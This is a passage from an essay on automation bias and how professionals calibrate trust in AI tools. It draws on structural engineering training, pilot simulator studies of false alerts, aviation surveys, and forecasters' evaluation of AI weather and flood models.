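| Reviewers | Errors caught by the junior | Errors caught by the senior | Errors left in 1,000 calculations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-trained junior, experienced senior | 80% | 90% | 0.6 |
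| Poorly trained junior, experienced senior | 20% | 90% | 2.4 |
| The same twenty years later, if the juniors' skill never improved | 20% | 20% | 19.2 |

In the second row, the firm lets through about two more errors per thousand calculations, which it might never detect. The serious loss comes when the experienced senior retires and a former junior takes her place. The last row shows the case where the junior has learned nothing in twenty years. This is too pessimistic, but smaller losses of skill would have a similar but smaller effect.

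Prevatt offers an argument but no data on whether AI has weakened anyone's judgement. His main example is that builders in tornado-prone regions still put up vulnerable houses, although researchers identified practical improvements after a tornado struck Lubbock, Texas, in 1970. This shows that a profession can fail to use what it knows, but the failure happened without AI, and building codes and costs could explain it. He also sees AI as a continuation of a long shift towards codes, software and divided tasks, so even a proven decline in judgement might have older causes.

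Engineers have adopted new tools before, and the senior engineers Prevatt spoke with compared AI to the slide rule, the calculator and finite element software. But an engineer using a calculator still has to decide how the beam's supports behave, and so practises that decision each time, whereas a chatbot can make it for her. Finite element software is a closer comparison. The CROSS cases show that some designers used it without understanding their structures, but not whether such designers became more common after the software arrived.

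AI could also help junior engineers learn. Structure magazine's *Transforming Structural Engineering* suggests asking it for a quick first check of reinforcement schedules against drawings, to show a junior engineer areas of concern before a full review. This would help her learn if she then did the full review and found what the AI had missed. If she checked only the areas it flagged, she would practise confirming its findings but get little practice in finding errors herself.

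Some engineering judgement draws on knowledge that isn't in any calculation. Rustell (2026), in *What's the role of engineering judgement in the age of AI?*, imagines a geotechnical engineer reviewing an AI-generated retaining wall design that passes every check. She looks at the site photographs and, drawing on decades of experience with London Clay, says she doesn't like the ground. Her doubt gives her a reason to order more tests, but an invented case can't show how often such doubts are right. A junior could do thousands of beam calculations by hand without learning to make this kind of judgement, so having juniors keep doing routine calculations would preserve only part of what senior engineers know.

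The most practical response is to control when junior engineers get AI tools. The Institution of Structural Engineers' *Implementing AI in structural engineering* suggests keeping the tools from the most junior engineers until they have shown that they understand the process. Senior engineers in NCSEA's discussions likewise wanted young engineers to master the fundamentals before relying on AI. The ACEC Research Institute recommends continuing to mentor juniors and giving them supervised opportunities to develop technical skill.

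Under a complete ban, juniors would get no supervised practice in finding AI errors, and some might use a chatbot on their own phones, where no senior engineer would see the answers. A firm could instead require a hand calculation first for each new type of problem. A junior would find the floor beam's moment by considering a cut at midspan, show her supervisor why the answer is 45 and not 30, and only then use AI for similar beams. To test whether she kept the skill, the firm could have her check a few calculations with planted errors each year, without AI, and compare her results with those of juniors who still work mainly by hand.

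## Aviation and natural-hazard decisions

A structural engineer who doubts a bending moment can hold back the drawing while she recalculates it. A pilot who sees an engine fire warning on his screen has no calculation to repeat and little time to act, but he can check whether the other fire indicators agree with it. A weather forecaster who receives an AI prediction of flooding tonight can't simulate the atmosphere by hand, so she compares the prediction with other models, radar and river gauges.

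The second source still has to be independent of the first, because two cockpit displays fed by the same faulty sensor will show the same wrong reading.

### Pilots and a false fire warning

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias*, tested pilots of aircraft with "glass cockpits", in which computer screens replace most of the dials. The automation sometimes failed during the simulated flights, so the pilots could make omission or commission errors. Pilots make an omission error when they miss a problem because the automation doesn't announce it, and a commission error when they follow a wrong announcement without checking it or despite contrary evidence. A structural engineer using a chatbot can make both. She makes a commission error if she accepts 30 kilonewton-metres for the floor beam, and an omission error if she doesn't notice that the chatbot never mentioned a required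 safety factor.

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. While the pilots prepared, the researchers reminded them that five other indicators would also show an engine fire. The alerting system then displayed a false fire message, and nearly all the pilots shut down the engine. In a questionnaire afterwards, the pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

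If an airline had surveyed these pilots, it would have found sensible, cautious opinions about the alerting system but learned almost nothing about what they did when the message appeared.

Their stated rule makes sense because engine fires are rare. Suppose, with invented figures, that one flight in 100,000 has an engine fire, and that the system detects 99% of fires but gives a false warning on one flight in 10,000. A million flights will then produce about 10 real warnings and 100 false ones, so only about 9% of warnings are real. Now suppose the pilot checks a separate indicator that comes on in 90% of fires and on 1% of flights without one.

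| What the pilot sees | Chance of a real fire |
|---|---|
| The warning alone | 9% |
| The warning, and the other indicator is on | 90% |
| The warning, and the other indicator is off | 1% |

One glance changes the answer from "probably false" to "almost certainly real" or "almost certainly false". But the figures don't determine what the pilot should do. Shutting down the engine on a 9% chance of fire may be the better choice if the aircraft flies safely on its remaining engines and a fire could destroy the aircraft. The pilots in the simulator can be faulted for acting against the rule they themselves endorsed.

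Mosier and colleagues found that pilots who described their decisions afterwards were likely to "remember" cues that would be expected in such an emergency but had not been there. A pilot who remembers a temperature rise that never happened will honestly report that he checked the warning against it. Such false memories are a more serious problem for surveys than exaggeration. The engineers who told Omni Calculator that they verify AI answers could be sincere and still be wrong about how often they do it.

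The experiment also tested whether accountability makes pilots more careful, but making some pilots more accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. The researchers found this link only when they looked through the data afterwards, and it may run either way, because a careful pilot might check more and also describe himself as accountable. It still raises a doubt about the engineer's seal, which makes her legally answerable for the design but doesn't ensure that she feels accountable when checking each beam.

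Aviation Today mentions another study in which 75% of crews with automatic sensing equipment shut down an engine, compared with 25% of those using paper checklists. The article presents this as further evidence that automation leads crews into error, but gives too little detail to show how the two groups otherwise differed.

### How an aid can improve the average and cause new errors

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment that compared people with and without a computer aid on the same events. Eighty undergraduates used a simplified flight simulator. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick, pressed a button at points along a map, and responded when any of several gauges entered a red zone. Half had the aid, which announced events and gave instructions. The researchers told these students that the gauges were always right but the aid could be wrong.

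The students faced 100 events. The aid handled 88 correctly, failed to announce six, and gave a wrong instruction on the other six.

| Average result | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 ordinary events | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Missed events among the six the aid did not announce | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of six | 3.9 | None to follow |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

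Students with the aid did better overall. They also missed 41% of the unannounced events, compared with 3% for students who had only the gauges, and followed 65% of the wrong instructions. (Skitka's discussion says they responded correctly to 65% of the unannounced events, but the averages give 59%.)

The aid's value depends on how harmful each kind of error is. With it, the students gave about 11 more correct responses on ordinary events and about six fewer on the events where it failed. If a mistake on one of those failure events was more than about 1.8 times as harmful as a mistake on an ordinary event, the students would have been better off without the aid. In a cockpit, the relative harm could be far higher, since an alerting system may miss a fire.

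The gain from the aid also depends on how often it fails. If the students behaved the same way at every failure rate and all errors were equally serious, the gain would disappear once the aid failed on about 20% of events, compared with 12% in the experiment. In practice, people would probably notice so many failures and rely on the aid less.

The students underestimated the aid. They guessed that it announced 81% of events and that 82% of its instructions were correct, when both figures were 94%. By the usual definition they distrusted it slightly, but they followed two-thirds of its wrong instructions even though accurate gauges showed the errors.

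Beliefs still made some difference. Students who thought the aid gave more wrong instructions followed fewer of them (*r* = −0.44). Skitka's text reverses this result, as if those who thought the aid most reliable made the fewest errors. Errors were more strongly linked to feeling that the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the gauges and the map (*r* = 0.66). Students answered these questions after the flights, so their answers may partly describe what they had just done instead of explaining it. But an engineer may treat beam calculations as the chatbot's job, and stop checking them, without thinking the chatbot is especially accurate.

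### Warnings, training and a second person

Skitka's next experiment tested several remedies on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. The researchers told all the students that the aid could fail. They told one group that it could check the aid's instructions against the gauges, and another group that it had to. A further group also learned what omission and commission errors are, why people make them and how to avoid them.

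| Training | Wrong instructions followed, out of six |
|---|---|
| Told they could check | 3.84 |
| Told they must check | 3.31 |
| Taught about both types of error | 2.59 |

Only the explanation of the errors made a significant difference. Ordering students to verify had no significant effect, nor did showing the word "Verify" on the screen beside each instruction. Even the best-trained group followed 43% of the wrong instructions. Students also missed an average of 1.85 of the six events that the aid did not flag, and no remedy reduced that number.

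Skitka, Mosier and Burdick report in the published version that pairs and individuals were equally likely to miss unannounced events and to follow wrong instructions. The co-pilots also had many multiplication problems to solve, which left them little time to watch the gauges. A real co-pilot, or an engineer reviewing work alongside several other projects, may be just as busy, but the study did not test how well a second person could do if checking were their only job.

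Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed research on automation bias and on complacency, which means watching an automated system less closely than one should. They conclude that both occur in experts as well as beginners, that practice alone doesn't overcome complacency, and that training, instructions and working in a team can't prevent automation bias.

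This sounds bleaker than the student experiment, where training led students to follow about a third fewer wrong instructions than the ordinary briefing did. The two findings are consistent if "prevent" means eliminate. For safety, a cut of a third is worth having but doesn't justify dropping other protections. The review's finding about experts also doesn't mean that skill is useless, since experts may still err but less often than beginners. In Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft-identification task, people who were better at the task changed their answers less often on an AI's advice.

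According to Parasuraman and Manzey, complacency appears when several tasks compete for a person's attention. The students also had to track a target, and pilots also have to fly the aircraft. A structural engineer can give a calculation her full attention if her firm allows her the time, so the rates from these experiments shouldn't be applied to her. Her situation is closer to that of the students and pilots when a deadline is near.

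### Meeting a failure instead of hearing about one

Those experiments used only verbal warnings. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey at the Berlin Institute of Technology, reports an experiment on whether people learn more when the aid actually fails during training. Engineering students ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an automated aid that sounded an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. Students could check the diagnosis by opening displays of tank levels, gas flows and recent readings.

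In a four-hour session, 24 students learned to find and repair faults without the aid, and on another day they practised with it. The experimenters told all of them that it might fail and that they should cross-check it. For half of the students, it then stayed silent during two of the ten practice faults, and the experimenters made sure they found out. The others saw it handle all ten correctly.

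The test lasted 100 minutes and included 14 faults. The aid worked perfectly for the first nine. It failed to announce the tenth and thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the fourteenth.

| Result | Only warned of failures | Met silent failures in training |
|---|---|---|
| Displays opened per minute while the aid reported no fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Missed the first unannounced fault | 80% | 18% |
| Missed the second unannounced fault | 22% | 18% |

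The researchers had to exclude one student, so each percentage is based on about ten people, but the difference at the first unannounced fault is too large to put down to chance (*p* < 0.01). By the second fault, the warned group had nearly caught up, apparently because experiencing one real failure had the same effect on them as the training had on the others. People can safely learn this way in a simulator, but in a spacecraft the first unannounced fault could be fatal.

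The training didn't help with the wrong diagnosis. Overall, 74% of the students accepted it and ordered the wrong repair, with almost no difference between the groups. Students who had met silent failures had learned that the alarm could stay silent, but they still trusted the diagnoses as much as the other students did. In an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper, the aid gave some students false diagnoses during training. These students checked later diagnoses more thoroughly than students who had only heard a warning, but they didn't look at the system any more often when no alarm was sounding.

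Trusting each function separately in this way is good calibration if the other function really is sound. But it complicates training, because trainees seem to need to encounter each type of failure. An engineering student who has caught a chatbot making an arithmetic error may have learned nothing that helps with wrong support conditions or a superseded code clause.

Looking at the evidence also wasn't always enough to catch the error. Students who rejected the false diagnosis had opened 89% of the relevant displays during the earlier faults, compared with 49% for those who accepted it. But about a fifth of those who accepted it did so right after opening every display they needed to prove it wrong. They may have looked without thinking, or seen the contradiction and trusted the aid anyway. A firm that records whether its engineers opened the drawing would count engineers who did the same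 as having checked.

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation*, varied how long people worked with the same kind of aid before it failed, and whether the failure was their first or second. Failures affected people more than the periods of reliable operation did. This finding and the near disappearance of the difference at the second unannounced fault suggest that a few planted failures could have a large effect. None of these experiments shows how long the effect lasts, and an airline would want to know whether it lasts through six months of flights without a failure.

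### What aviation professionals say about AI

The aids in these experiments predate modern AI. More recent aviation research is mostly opinion surveys, which can't show whether people have become better at rejecting wrong advice.

Halawi, Miller and Holley (2024), in *Fostering trust in artificial intelligence in commercial aviation*, surveyed 310 people (360 according to the methods section), recruited through social media, mainly LinkedIn. Trust averaged 3.96, where 4 was neutral. They report that the difference from neutral was statistically significant at *p* < 0.001, which is hard to believe. With 310 people, a gap of 0.04 points would reach that level only if the scores had a standard deviation of about 0.2, with nearly everyone almost exactly neutral, but the paper's charts show opinions spread from strong agreement to strong disagreement. The safest reading is that average trust was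 close to neutral.

More experienced people tended to be more sceptical of AI. Among people with up to five years in their jobs, more agreed than disagreed that they would trust an AI tool to avoid a mistake without their intervention, but more disagreed among those with five to ten years or more than fifteen. People with doctorates were also more doubtful about relying on AI for important decisions, while senior managers were more inclined than junior staff to believe that AI gives reliable results.

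Halawi and colleagues chart these patterns but do not test whether they could be due to chance. People with longer service also tend to be older, and middle-aged respondents were more sceptical than young ones, so years on the job may not be the cause. The age chart includes a category for people under 18, which is odd in a survey of professionals. The survey did not compare people by how much they knew about AI.

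The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which regulates civil aviation in the EU, surveyed professionals about eight imagined future uses of AI. *Aviation industry cautiously optimistic about AI, finds EASA survey* (Sampson, 2025) reports that 231 responded in January 2024. According to EASA's *Ethics for Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*, their ratings of comfort, trust and acceptance averaged 4.4 out of 7, and two-thirds rejected at least one of the uses.

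The two-thirds figure is weaker evidence of hostility than it sounds, because it counts everyone who rejected at least one of eight uses. If each person had a 13% chance of rejecting any one use, independently of the others, 67% would reject at least one. People who reject one use probably tend to reject others, so the average rejection rate may be higher, but it can't be calculated from this figure.

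Answers about regulation varied more with the task. Slides published by ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, show that 98.3% of respondents wanted regulation for a use in which people team up with AI, compared with 80.5% for a system that assigns airlines to airport terminals. This ranking is sensible, since the harm from a bad terminal assignment is that passengers walk further. But wanting regulation doesn't necessarily indicate distrust, because a person could want oversight even of a tool they think is excellent.

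"Aviation professional" is also too broad a category for a question about checking. Pilots have to judge an alert while they fly. An air traffic controller who doubts a predicted conflict between two flights can look at the radar or ask a pilot for the aircraft's altitude, but has only minutes. Certification engineers, who decide whether a system is safe enough to put in an aircraft, work from calculations and test records, often over months, and can have an analysis repeated by another method. Their checking is more like a structural engineer's than a pilot's. The experiments on automation bias tested pilots and students, and neither survey's published averages separate the three professions, so there is no good basis for saying which of them trusts AI most.

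*Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*, a joint paper by the pilots' associations ECA and IFALPA, treats calibrated trust as a separate subject alongside training and accountability. Calibrated trust might mean a measured failure rate to a certification engineer, but for a pilot it has to mean knowing which alerts to doubt as they occur.

### How forecasters come to trust new guidance

Weather forecasters have used computer predictions for decades, and call them guidance because the forecaster decides what to tell the public. Cains, Wirz, Demuth and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring NWS Forecasters' Assessment of AI Guidance Trustworthiness*, interviewed 16 forecasters at the US National Weather Service, each about one of two new AI products. One product estimated the probability of severe hail, and the other classified storms by how they were organised. The researchers asked how the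 AI method, its training data, its inputs, its record and its developers affected the forecasters' judgement. They concluded that forecasters come to judge guidance as trustworthy over time rather than when they first see it.

*National Weather Service (NWS) Forecasters' Perceptions of AI/ML and Its Use in Operational Forecasting* (Wirz, Demuth, Cains and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger set of interviews, with 29 forecasters. Their familiarity with AI varied widely. Most were tentatively open to using it, and the label "AI" did not put them off. Both studies record what forecasters say, so they can't show whether forecasters reject the guidance when it is wrong.

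Forecasters can check a tool's accuracy unusually well by running it on past days and comparing its forecasts with what happened. Suppose a hail model gave a probability of 30% on each of 100 past days. If hail fell on about 30 of them, the model's probabilities are about right. If it fell on only 10, they are too high, and a forecaster who knows this can lower the next one. Chance alone would move the count by four or five days either way, so a test on 100 days can reveal only large errors.

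The comparison can also show where the model fails. A forecaster might find that it does well with large organised storms and badly with isolated ones, or that it exaggerates near mountains. Her trust would then vary by task, as the Limerick students' trust did after three kinds of beam problem, but it would be based on hundreds of cases.

An engineer has to choose the right score when judging predictions of rare events. In 1884 John Park Finley, of the US Army's weather service, issued 2,803 forecasts of whether tornadoes would occur, and 96.6% were right. Critics pointed out that he would have been right 98.2% of the time if he had never predicted a tornado, because tornadoes occurred in only 51 cases. It is more useful to know that he predicted 28 of those 51 cases and that 28 of his 100 tornado predictions came true. A single accuracy score for an AI tool can mislead in the same way when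 the dangerous case is rare.

Records of what happened also have gaps. If hail falls on an empty field at night, nobody may report it, and a correct prediction is then counted as a false alarm.

### Why extremes give so little practice

People most want reliable warnings of events such as a flood that has a 1% chance of happening in any year. A forecaster who works on one river for 30 years has a 26% chance of ever seeing one there, so she can't learn from experience how well the forecasting tool predicts such floods.

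A short record is weak evidence that a tool is reliable, even if the record is perfect. For a tool that has warned of every extreme flood so far, the table gives the highest miss rate at which the tool would still have at least a 5% chance of such a record, assuming the floods are independent.

| Extreme floods, all correctly predicted | The tool could still be missing |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
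| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |

After three successes the forecaster may feel confident, but the tool could still miss most future floods. The table uses the formula $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$, where *n* is the number of floods. For large *n*, this is about 3/*n*.

Forecasters can collect more cases by combining records from many rivers. If a flood of a given size occurs on each river once a century on average, 200 rivers would have about two a year between them. But one storm can flood ten neighbouring rivers, and ten correct forecasts in one storm are much weaker evidence of a tool's reliability than ten in separate storms. A tool's record on large, slow rivers may also be a poor guide to how it will perform in a steep valley where water rises within an hour.

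A tool may handle ordinary days well and extreme ones badly, so its performance on ordinary days is not a reliable guide to how it will handle extremes. This is a particular worry with AI weather models, because most of them learn how the atmosphere changes from decades of past weather, while conventional models calculate the changes from the laws of physics. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested what happens when the past contains no example of an extreme storm. They trained versions of the AI model FourCastNet with and without the strongest tropical cyclones, categories 3 to 5, and had each version forecast category 5 storms.

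The versions were about equally accurate on global weather in general, so a forecaster who compared them on everyday weather would have had no reason to prefer one. But the version trained without strong cyclones from anywhere could not accurately forecast the category 5 storms. Versions trained without strong cyclones from only one ocean basin had some skill at forecasting them there, which suggests that a model can apply what it learned in one region to another.

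Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result with real records in *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. They compared several AI models, including GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, with the European weather centre's main physics-based model. The physics-based model made smaller errors on record heat, cold and wind, and the AI models tended to predict records that were too mild. These AI models are no longer the newest, and developers may have reduced the problem, but this is hard to confirm for the reason given in the table.

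AI does better on floods that are serious but less rare. Nearing, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Global prediction of extreme floods in ungauged watersheds*, found that an AI system predicted once-in-five-years floods about as well as, or better than, an established global system predicted once-a-year floods. This is a real gain for places without river gauges, but such floods are far more common than once-in-a-century floods.

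After an earthquake, feedback on a damage-mapping tool depends on which buildings people visit. After the Myanmar earthquake of March 2025, Microsoft used AI on satellite images to map damaged buildings in Mandalay, as a preliminary guide that needed confirmation on the ground. Suppose a similar tool assesses 10,000 buildings, 500 of them destroyed, and flags 400 of the destroyed buildings along with 475 that are still standing. Rescue teams who visit the 875 flagged buildings will find that more than half are false alarms, and may conclude that the tool is too cautious. They won't find the 100 destroyed buildings it missed, because nobody sent them there. Those could easily include buildings whose ground floor has collapsed beneath an undamaged roof.

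To learn about the misses, teams would have to visit some of the 9,125 unflagged buildings, about one in a hundred of which had been destroyed. Few coordinators would spare a team for that in the first days, but they could do it later, in time to improve decisions after the next earthquake.

### Feedback, time and base rates compared

Pilots and forecasters face different obstacles when they try to learn how far to trust a tool.

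| Decision | Time to decide | Independent evidence | When the user learns the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pilot gets an engine-fire warning | Seconds or minutes | Other instruments | Often after landing |
| A forecaster gets a hail prediction for tomorrow | Hours | Other models, radar, past cases | The next day |
| A forecaster gets a record flood prediction | Hours or days | River gauges, other models | Within days, but perhaps once in a career |
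| A structural engineer gets a bending moment | Days or weeks | Hand calculation, the code | Perhaps never |

Of the four, the hail forecaster is best placed to develop calibrated trust, because there are many cases and the outcome of each is known the next morning. The structural engineer gets the worst feedback but has the best means of checking. If she can check the tool's answer for a particular beam in a minute, she doesn't have to learn from experience how often it gets beams wrong.

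Few pilots ever have a real engine fire, but a crew can practise one several times in an afternoon in a simulator. Forecasters can also replay a historic storm, with the tool's predictions appearing hour by hour. The weakness of both methods is that people expect trouble in an exercise. A pilot who knows that the instructor will plant a false warning has a reason to check that he lacks on an ordinary flight. Including sessions in which nothing goes wrong would make the practice more realistic, but those hours are expensive and would teach the crew little else.

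When real fires are rare, most warnings may be false, and a crew that has met several false ones may begin to ignore warnings. The aid is also almost always correct when it gives no warning, so the crew gets no practice in noticing a problem on its own. Including failures in training can help with both problems, but the Berlin experiments suggest this works only if trainees experience both false warnings and failures to warn.

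### When the aid can argue

The aids in these experiments gave short messages, such as the name of a fault or the button to press, whereas a language model can add a paragraph of reasons. Some of the older findings probably still apply to language models, because they concern the person's attention and effort more than the form of the message. People who say an aid is fallible may still follow it, and busy people are likely to miss what it leaves out. There is no obvious reason to expect a general warning that "AI can make mistakes" to work better than the warnings the students heard.

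The effect of explanations on commission errors is less clear. In the simulated flights, the fire message contradicted the other indicators, and nothing on the screen explained why. A language model could state that the temperature reads normal only because the sensor has burned out, which would give the pilot a reason to discount evidence that should have stopped him from acting on the message. Explanations might also add to the false memories that Mosier and colleagues found, if pilots later confuse a cue they read about with one they saw.

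Explanations could also help by giving users something more specific to check than a bare instruction does. If the model writes that the exhaust temperature has passed 900 degrees, the pilot can look at the gauge and see 600. The effect may depend on whether the explanation includes claims that users have time to check, and on whether they check them or take the detail as a sign that the answer was carefully produced.

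The closest evidence comes from Jones and colleagues' quiz experiments, in which people without feedback often followed an AI that argued for wrong answers. They had no instruments to check and were not dealing with an emergency. A proper test would measure how often pilots or forecasters follow the same correct and incorrect recommendations with and without explanations, under a realistic time limit and with independent instruments in view.

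A language model can fail in many more ways than the Berlin aid, and a new version may fail differently from the one people trained with. These experiments did not test whether trainees could learn something general from a varied set of failures, such as a habit of looking at the instruments before reading the explanation.
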